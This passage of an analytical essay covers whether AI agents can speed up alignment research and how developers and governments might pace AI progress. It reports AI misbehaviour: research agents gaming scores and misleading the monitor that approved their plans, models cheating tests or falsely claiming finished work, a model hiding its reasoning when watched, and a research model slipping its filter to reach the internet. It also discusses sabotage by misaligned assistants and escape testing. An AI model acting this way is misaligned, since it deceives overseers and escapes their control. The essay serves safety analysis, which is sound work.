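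These methods carried over better than those from April. They improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always helped when Petri, an automated auditing tool, tried to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise.

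Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each spent up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison between the agents and the human researchers wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' results are also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Comparing averages also makes the difference look larger than comparing the best methods does.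 On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the average human idea, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. For problems like these, researchers may therefore contribute more by designing tests and checking results than by suggesting methods.

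In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent in the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best approach used only about 2,400 training examples.

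Sixty hours would fit into even a very short window. But Sonnet 5 wasn't much weaker than the model it was training. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also received some training relevant to alignment. And Sonnet 5 could concentrate on the ten failures scored in the audit, while Anthropic's full training has to prevent many others.

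Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the records of the main experiment to look for cheating. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 records, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success.

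The 2.4 per cent is a minimum, since it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the one that cheated. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Chen and colleagues list other limits. They didn't test whether the repairs last through a lot of further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. The repairs may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Failures that are new or very rare have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Some failures appear only when a model works on its own for days, so agents couldn't test hundreds of repairs in a weekend. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized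 Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the results better.

### Research that is hard to grade

In both experiments, agents learned within hours whether a method had worked. Much alignment research has no score that would show this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, for which nobody can state exactly what counts as success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is reliably poor.

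The most important of these is deciding whether the next AI system is safe to use. A developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and signs in the network's internals, because it can't give the system a real opportunity to take over and watch what happens. It then has to judge how well this evidence predicts behaviour that nobody has observed.

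Combining the evidence is difficult even if every result is correct, because tests can share a blind spot, as repeated checks by one monitor can. Suppose a misaligned system has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in ten million tries. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all the tests share a false assumption, such as that the system can't tell when it is being tested, and that a misaligned system would then pass every one. Its chance of passing all ten rises to about 5 per cent, roughly half a million times higher. Thousands more tests from the same agents might barely reduce it.

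Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might, for example, give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

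There are early signs of this problem in easier work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases. People can catch this by running the code. They would have more trouble catching an agent that exaggerated how much an experiment showed about a future model's motives.

Scientists in other fields eventually correct such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded the field otherwise. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance if their mistake leads a developer to release a decisive system.

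If AI agents find no way to align the next system, a developer with limited time at least knows this and can keep the system switched off. A convincing but mistaken safety assessment is worse, because the developer may switch the system on and lose whatever time hardening had gained.

The April experiment was partly an attempt to get around this difficulty. Anthropic chose a problem with a clear score, but a general method for learning from a weak teacher might let people train agents to do research that people can't judge well. The agents' uneven results in coding suggest they hadn't yet found such a method.

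### Carlsmith's three objections

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith lists three basic objections to using AI systems for safety work. People may be unable to tell whether the work is good, the systems may sabotage it, and any system capable enough to help may also be capable of taking over.

**Evaluation failure.** Carlsmith accepts that people are bad at judging what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, long-range forecasting and overall plans for AI safety, because they can only think and argue about it. But a lot of alignment research is closer to ordinary experimental science, which people judge fairly well. It has an advantage over neuroscience, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times, look inside it and change individual parts.

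Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, agents could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help. Researchers could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade. The results would give them evidence about how well the model does on problems too hard for them to grade.

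This seems the most promising answer to the objection, but planted errors might be easier to find than the ones agents make by accident. The alignment researcher Seth Herd told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Ryan Greenblatt partly blames training that penalises a model for pointing out faults in its own work. Some of these faults are easy to uncover, as users of Claude Opus 4.5 found when it would overlook a glaring problem but identify it as soon as they asked.

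Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies need to check AI work in biology, engineering and AI development itself, and will spend heavily on learning how. However, they may learn too late, and a mistake in a product design is usually less serious than one in a safety assessment. A reader of the forum version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objected that companies can ultimately judge capability research by measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. That difference might remain however much effort companies make.

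A misaligned research assistant might sabotage its work by planting errors or withholding its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to make progress despite this risk. The first systems capable of doing the research may not be plotting anything, especially if they resemble today's. If they are, developers may be able to detect this and train it away. If that fails, people might still get useful research out of them by checking every result and blocking ways for them to escape.

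Carlsmith finds this last approach frightening and would rely on it only until the research produced assistants that people could trust. It would work best for experiments, which a second team can repeat. A flaw in an overall safety strategy would be much harder to catch. People checking the work also can't see ideas that the assistant never mentioned, though training might get it to share them if people can recognise good work.

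The experiments of 2026 provide little evidence about how likely sabotage is. The agents cheated to get higher scores, which made their research look better than it was. There was no sign that they wanted the research to fail, but a careful saboteur could have produced the same records as an honest researcher.

AI systems used for alignment research could themselves be dangerous. Hardening addresses this directly by raising the level of capability an AI would need to take over, so people can use somewhat more capable assistants before reaching that level. Limiting the assistants' access to outside systems also helps.

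Hardening doesn't help with the other two objections, because an assistant can do bad research without attacking anything outside the company.

### Twenty years of research in six months

Even trustworthy AI assistants would need time to do the research. Greenblatt roughly estimated how much in September 2025, in the comments on Raemon's forum post *The title is reasonable* (2025). Greenblatt imagined a company that spends 5 per cent of its resources on reducing the risk of AI takeover and the rest on making AI more capable, and that eventually builds systems to which it can hand all its safety work.

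Greenblatt guessed that these systems would find a lasting solution to alignment if more than 100,000 copies worked side by side for 20 years. These are 20 years of sequential work, in which each step can build on the one before. If the copies think 40 times faster than people, the calendar time is:

20 years / 40 = 6 months

At that speed, three extra months add ten years of work. Whether that matters depends on how long the window already was. With a four-month window, the extra time would raise the total from 13 years of work to 23, which is enough. With a one-month window, it would raise the total from 3 years to 13, which is still too little. An eight-month window would already be long enough without the extra time.

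In Greenblatt's version, the work has to finish before AI becomes far more capable than the systems doing it, which he measured as a gain of three standard deviations. He thought there was a 65 per cent chance that this would happen within six months. But the company would build better researchers along the way. He supposed that after a gain of one standard deviation they would work three times as fast as at the start, and after two, ten times as fast. If each stage lasts equally long, they average:

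40 × (1 + 3 + 10) / 3 ≈ 187 years of work per calendar year

Twenty years of work would then take about 39 days. Greenblatt's own estimate was about 0.05 years, or 18 days, and he gave this stage perhaps an 80 per cent chance of success.

Greenblatt was much less hopeful that the company would first reach the point where it could safely hand over the work. He put the chance of failure at about 70 per cent if companies directed their safety effort as he expected, and about 25 per cent if they directed it ideally. (He later called one of the guesses behind the 70 per cent too pessimistic.) Combined with the 80 per cent, these figures give an overall chance of success of 24 or 60 per cent. Most of the danger therefore comes before the handover, when people are still deciding how far to trust their AI assistants, so extra time is probably more valuable then than afterwards.

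The calculation also assumes that everything speeds up by the same factor, including experiments. If a share f of the work can't go any faster, 20 years of work take:

20 × (f + (1 − f) / 40) years

| Share of the work that can't speed up | Time for 20 years of work | Work done in three extra months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 10 years |
| 1% | 8 months | 7 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 2 years |
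| 30% | 6.4 years | 9 months |

Even a little waiting therefore removes most of the advantage of thinking fast. The agents in the August experiment could try many repairs because each took half an hour to train, but thinking faster would hardly shorten the year-long experiments described earlier.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, doubted that companies could get enough work out of AI systems without a substantial pause. Greenblatt had earlier mentioned a million AI systems working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much labour as 100,000 working for 20. Habryka asked how both figures could be right. Greenblatt replied that the larger one was only an example, and that a 50-fold difference was within his margin of error anyway. If each system had to work for 100 years at 40 times human speed, the job would take two and a half years, and three extra months would cover only a tenth of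 it.

Soares objected to the whole approach. He doubts that large amounts of mediocre work can add up to a solution, and that people can tell when such research is on the right track. If he is right, having more years for this research would make little difference.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Greenblatt was too pessimistic about the handover. He argued that companies will by then have had to learn how to get good judgement from AI on hard-to-check tasks, because their capability research will need it too. Greenblatt answered that alignment research still gives poorer feedback, particularly when researchers are studying systems that try to avoid detection. Shah replied that much useful work, including research on how networks function internally, doesn't require such systems. But Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, said it was unclear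 whether this work would reduce the risk from those systems.

The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Greenblatt had treated the amount of alignment work needed as separate from the speed of AI progress, when the two are probably connected. If AI advances slowly because good ideas are hard to find, ideas for alignment may be hard to find too. A world with a two-year window might then need 80 years of alignment research, while one with a three-month window might need only ten. If AIs did the research at 40 times human speed, both worlds would have just enough time. Greenblatt mostly agreed that a connection was likely and said his estimate had left it out.

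## Whether faster capability work uses up the time

AI systems that speed up alignment research can speed up capability research too. Suppose they multiply the pace of capability progress by a and the pace of alignment progress by b. A rise in the takeover threshold that would have bought six months at the old pace now buys only 6/a months, because the frontier covers the same distance sooner. In that time, researchers do as much alignment work as they would once have done in:

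6b / a months

If capability and alignment work both go six times as fast, the extra time lasts only one calendar month, but researchers still fit six months of alignment work into it. If capability work goes six times as fast and alignment work only twice as fast, they get two months' worth done.

| Speed of capability work | Alignment at the old speed | Alignment twice as fast | Alignment six times as fast |
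|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 6 months of work | 12 months | 36 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Six times as fast | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |

### Defences and institutions that can't be hurried

The formula assumes that defenders raise the threshold by the same amount however fast the frontier moves. This is unrealistic for many defences. Electricians have to fit air filters one building at a time, and a power company can replace old control systems only during planned shutdowns. Researchers have to wait a year to find out whether a vaccine protects people for that long.

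Institutions are slow for other reasons. Legislators have to agree on a bill, officials have to write the rules, and companies need time to comply. The American DNA-screening policy will take 29 months from the president's order to full effect, and better AI would shorten only some of that. Software is the main exception, since AI can write patches and proofs quickly, though people still have to install the patches.

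Suppose a three-year programme of filters and mask factories would raise the threshold evenly by a total of 7 points, and the frontier would reach the old threshold just as the programme finished. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, the programme gains six months. If capability work goes six times as fast from the start, the frontier reaches the old threshold after six months, when only a sixth of the programme is finished. The threshold has then risen by about 1.2 points, which the frontier covers in five days. The time gained shrinks by a factor of 36 instead of six. Even if alignment research went twice as fast, researchers would do only as much in those five days as they would have done in ten at the old pace.

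Anyone who expects a speed-up of this size should therefore favour defences that people can finish within months, or start the slow ones now.

### How much faster capability work has become

The highest estimate of a comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text in OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

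Seven is probably too high for capability as a whole. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, which this measure leaves out. The recent fall in loss looks fast partly because the earlier one was so slow. OpenAI may also have changed how its models divide text into pieces, which would make old and new scores hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

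METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a lower figure. Anthropic showed METR a great deal of internal data but removed most of the strongest evidence from the public report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explains most of the current acceleration. OpenAI, by contrast, attributes its faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and computing investments, and a smaller part to automation.

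OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates would make a only about 1.2, lower than the other two figures, but the 16.4-point average includes months before the 2026 acceleration.

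The choice of measure has affected earlier findings about whether AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools, rose at a steady rate.

A reasonable guess for a in late 2026 is about 2, but it could soon be much higher. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of pretraining discoveries, like the recent series in mathematics, could conceivably begin in 2027. If a reached 7 while b stayed at 2, a rise in the threshold that was once worth six months would be worth 1.7 months.

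Counts of AI labour are higher, but they don't measure a. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. The Russian report gives a later figure of 5.7 a day per researcher, up from 0.5. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent produces anything useful. As agents take over the easy tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks agents can't do, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

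Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, each researcher at Anthropic gets more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree.

### Whether alignment work keeps up

Estimating b is harder, because alignment has no equivalent of the capabilities index. The best available figures measure effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The company hired new people and moved existing researchers over, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. The percentage increase doesn't show what share of the company's research is about safety.

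That share matters a lot, because moving a few people can change b much more than a. Suppose a company spends 5 per cent of its research effort on safety, as in Greenblatt's example, and raises this to 10 per cent. If progress is proportional to effort, alignment work doubles while capability work falls by only about 5 per cent. Few other measures would raise b/a so much with so small a shift in effort, although the company would need enough people who could do the work.

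There are signs that AI helps capability research more than alignment research. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra models, and said AI had only helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of their solutions with AI, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. The agents also succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. Alignment researchers need such environments to test how models behave.

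Agents have the most trouble with research that is hard to score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers found problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers who rejected the agents' versions knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these are the kinds of mistakes that would matter most in research on whether a new system is safe.

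All this suggests that b/a may be lowest in a middle period. At first, people do nearly all research and both kinds of work go at their old speeds. Then AI takes over the tasks whose results it can check. Capability research probably has more of these, because a lower loss or a higher benchmark score shows quickly that something worked. Suppose AI makes checkable tasks ten times as fast, and that they make up 90 per cent of capability research but only 60 per cent of alignment research. Then:

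a = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

b = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

A threshold rise that was once worth six months is now worth about two and a half. If AI later becomes just as good at the remaining tasks, both speeds reach ten and the rise is worth six months again. The danger is that the frontier crosses the takeover threshold before then.

The August experiments on repairing known failures suggest that alignment research might have more checkable tasks than this example assumes. But Pachocki, who expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, thinks this progress is unlikely to be fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as it could. He therefore expects that either developers will hold pretraining back or safety will fall behind.

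### Whether safer conditions make developers less careful

Developers may respond to hardening by speeding up capability work, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This reaction, known as risk compensation, would use up some of the time that hardening gains. It can happen even if a developer is sensible and wants to avoid a catastrophe.

Bostrom's simple timing model gives an extreme example. If people launch superintelligence at the best moment for those now alive, the risk at launch is:

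(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The formula does not include the starting risk, p₀. Suppose safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and better defences reduce the risk from launching immediately to 20 per cent, down from 50. The best wait falls from 9.4 years to 8.1 months, so people get the benefits of superintelligence almost nine years earlier, but the risk at launch is 18.6 per cent in both cases.

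The shorter wait fully offsets the safety gain from hardening only because each year of safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk. If the early years remove a larger share than the later ones, a shorter wait loses only the least productive years, and part of the safety gain survives. Hardening also lowers the risk directly once the developer has no waiting left to cut, which in this example happens when the starting risk is already below 18.6 per cent.

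Competition adds another reason to be less careful. Carlsmith describes a race in which each of two countries can rush to build superintelligence or hold back. Each country puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it rushes alone and 60 per cent if its rival does, because it trusts itself more. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent.

Suppose that a country values a world it leads at 1, a shared world at 0.8, a world its rival leads at 0.6 and extinction at zero, and that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Suppose also that hardening cuts every extinction risk by 60 per cent. Only the extinction risks for the first three outcomes come from Carlsmith.

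| What happens | Extinction risk | Value to the first country | Extinction risk after hardening | Value after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country rushes | 10% | 0.72 | 4% | 0.77 |
| Only the first country rushes | 50% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Only its rival rushes | 60% | 0.24 | 24% | 0.46 |
| Both rush | 55% | 0.37 | 22% | 0.63 |

Before hardening, each country does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.72 and rushing 0.50. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.37 and holding back 0.24. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate but may leave to chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

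After hardening, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing while the rival holds back is now worth 0.80, slightly more than the 0.77 from mutual restraint, so both countries rush. If both were holding back before, the extinction risk rises from 10 to 22 per cent, even though hardening made every choice safer. If both were already rushing, the risk falls from 55 to 22 per cent.

Let k be the share of each risk that remains after hardening, p the original risk when one country rushes alone, q the original risk when neither does, and m the value of a shared world. Hardening makes a country abandon mutual restraint when:

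k < (1 − m) / (p − mq)

With the numbers above, this happens once hardening has removed more than about 52 per cent of the risk. If the countries value a shared world at 0.95, hardening would have to remove about 88 per cent. Restraint therefore survives much more hardening when rivals don't greatly mind sharing the future. Anything that makes them trust each other more also makes hardening less likely to backfire.

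The leading AI companies were already racing in 2026, so hardening seems more likely to have reduced the danger than increased it. This could change if governments reached a real agreement to slow down and some later concluded that good defences had made it unnecessary.

The events of 2026 provide only indirect evidence of risk compensation. Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This is evidence that a developer is prepared to adjust its caution to its rivals' behaviour, not to the state of society's defences. Project Glasswing is closer to direct evidence, since Anthropic held back a model while its partners fixed software. Direct evidence would have to show that developers trained or released models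 sooner because outside defences had improved, rather than because of competition.

### What OpenAI did with its pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, in August and September, and spent most of each pause on containment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

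The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff used the time to isolate untrusted code, tighten network restrictions, attack their own research systems to find weaknesses and extend their monitoring. The new monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

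OpenAI also prioritized moving its safety and alignment work onto the secured systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers trained smaller models to gather more evidence of alignment.

Most of this work was computer security. Some of it counts as alignment research because monitors help people check what a model is doing, but two weeks is too short for much work on why training produces misaligned models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* likewise says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections against misuse and unauthorised actions.

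The delay left important questions open. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The second pause began after a research model got onto the internet on 20 September. The model had been training on a search task with a stored copy of the web, and found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* says restarting required confirmation that the gap was closed and further testing by people or agents trying to break out. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though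 the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had used a vast amount of computing power running AI agents to search its training systems for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. The company patched the flaws and removed live internet access from frontier training. But on 23 October, METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

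At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by about half a point in two weeks, so neither pause would have lengthened the window much even if every developer had joined in. Their longer-term effects may matter more. During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review at each stage of development and had held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these rules slow the company's releases.

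OpenAI's experience suggests that a short period gained by hardening may be spent on urgent fixes unless someone has already set aside staff and computing power for questions that take longer to answer. A company that has just had a security failure will naturally spend the next few weeks fixing it.

### The debate about pacing

More than 1,300 employees, from every frontier AI company in the United States, have asked the government in an open letter to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support. The signatories are asking for the ability to slow down, and governments could then decide whether to use it.

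Fist and Khan say the letter assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They find the first claim plausible but uncertain. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But shortages of chips or data could slow progress, and skill at tasks with checkable answers might not carry over to messier ones.

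On the second claim, Fist and Khan worry that full automation would bring dangers sooner while leaving people with less oversight. They can't rule out jumps in ability as large as the one with Claude Mythos every week, or even every day. Defenders needed months to deal with part of what that model found, so such a pace would overwhelm almost any hardening programme. Fist and Khan also point out that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, so faster progress would widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can defend against.

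They conclude that the United States should make preparations that would cost little if the fears proved exaggerated. This seems right given the uncertainty about *a*. If *a* stays near 2, hardening keeps half its value in calendar time and governments may never need to slow capability work. If *a* rises towards 7, governments that have not prepared will have very little time to build a system for slowing it.

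OpenAI's leaders have also talked about acting with their competitors. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reach a particular safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

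Under an agreed limit, capability work could continue only as fast as safety work allowed. But capability is hard to measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare, and a company could keep its loss above the limit while making its models much more capable through later training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also questions whether rivals and the makers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

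Rodriguez compares two other designs. Under safety checkpoints, a company could build freely until a model showed a dangerous ability, and would then have to prove that it could control the model before going further. The delay would last only as long as the problem, but the rule depends on safety tests that models can increasingly recognise. A speed limit would cap the computing power for each training run and raise the cap slowly. It would take effect before a dangerous model existed, but companies would keep learning to do more with the same computing power.

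Hardening and pacing needn't compete for support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for both. It describes the present as a "defender's window", an idea similar to Toner's adaptation buffer, and calls for companies and governments to pace frontier AI development so that safety keeps up.

### Spending a lead, and restraint between rivals

A company that is ahead can use its lead to slow down without its rivals' agreement. But faster progress shortens a lead, just as it shortens a window. Rodriguez expects a company that pauses alone to lose more ground as progress speeds up, since a rival with automated researchers might make several months' progress during a one-month pause.

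Carlsmith also worries that companies will race to build a lead they can later use for safety work, and that the racing will leave everyone with less time overall. A company can instead drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research, but the remaining developers still pose the danger.

Faster capability work does not shorten a pause that covers everyone at the frontier. If alignment research goes twice as fast as it used to, a one-month pause allows two months of old-speed work. If capability work goes six times as fast, a rise in the threshold that once provided six months now provides one, which allows the same two months of old-speed work. This comparison slightly overstates the pause's advantage, because hardening lets researchers study newer models as they arrive.

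Carlsmith is relatively hopeful about restraint within one country. Aviation regulators can stop an unsafe aircraft from flying without building aircraft themselves, and a similar body could require every AI company to provide evidence of safety without taking control of AI. He thinks governments will quite likely introduce regulation with real force as AI transforms more of the economy, though he is less sure it will be enough.

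Restraint between countries is harder, even if the stag-hunt argument is right. A government that does not believe in the danger would rush ahead whatever the others did. Governments may also assume that their rivals will cheat and so cheat first, which leads the rivals to cheat too. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters that countries show they are willing to hold back if others do.

Even an honest agreement would become less effective as secret projects improved their training methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's chips would catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Research would probably slow down during a pause, which would lengthen these times, but if AI doubled the speed of research, the times would halve.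 Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be fairly confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

Deciding when to restart is also difficult, because an inspector needs to know how a new system works to judge whether it is safe. A national regulator can keep that information from competitors, but an international body with both American and Chinese staff could hardly promise the same, and any leak would help secret projects catch up. Countries could avoid the problem by refusing to approve any new system, but then the agreement would have no way to end safely.

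The most serious argument against restraint is that it could concentrate power. If countries merged their AI projects, or one country used military superiority to stop everyone else, a small group could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Restraint could also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. Carlsmith accepts that these two risks could outweigh the benefits of some agreements, even when a real danger of misalignment remains. But an unrestrained race can also concentrate power, and a slower one would give countries more time to build checks on power.

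Carlsmith still favours a major effort to make restraint possible, because the first few extra years would probably be the most valuable for alignment research. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability to one long pause followed by a renewed race. These standards would have to leave alignment researchers with enough chips and capable enough AI systems to do their work. That makes enforcement harder, since people could use the same chips and AI systems for the capability research that the standards are meant to stop.
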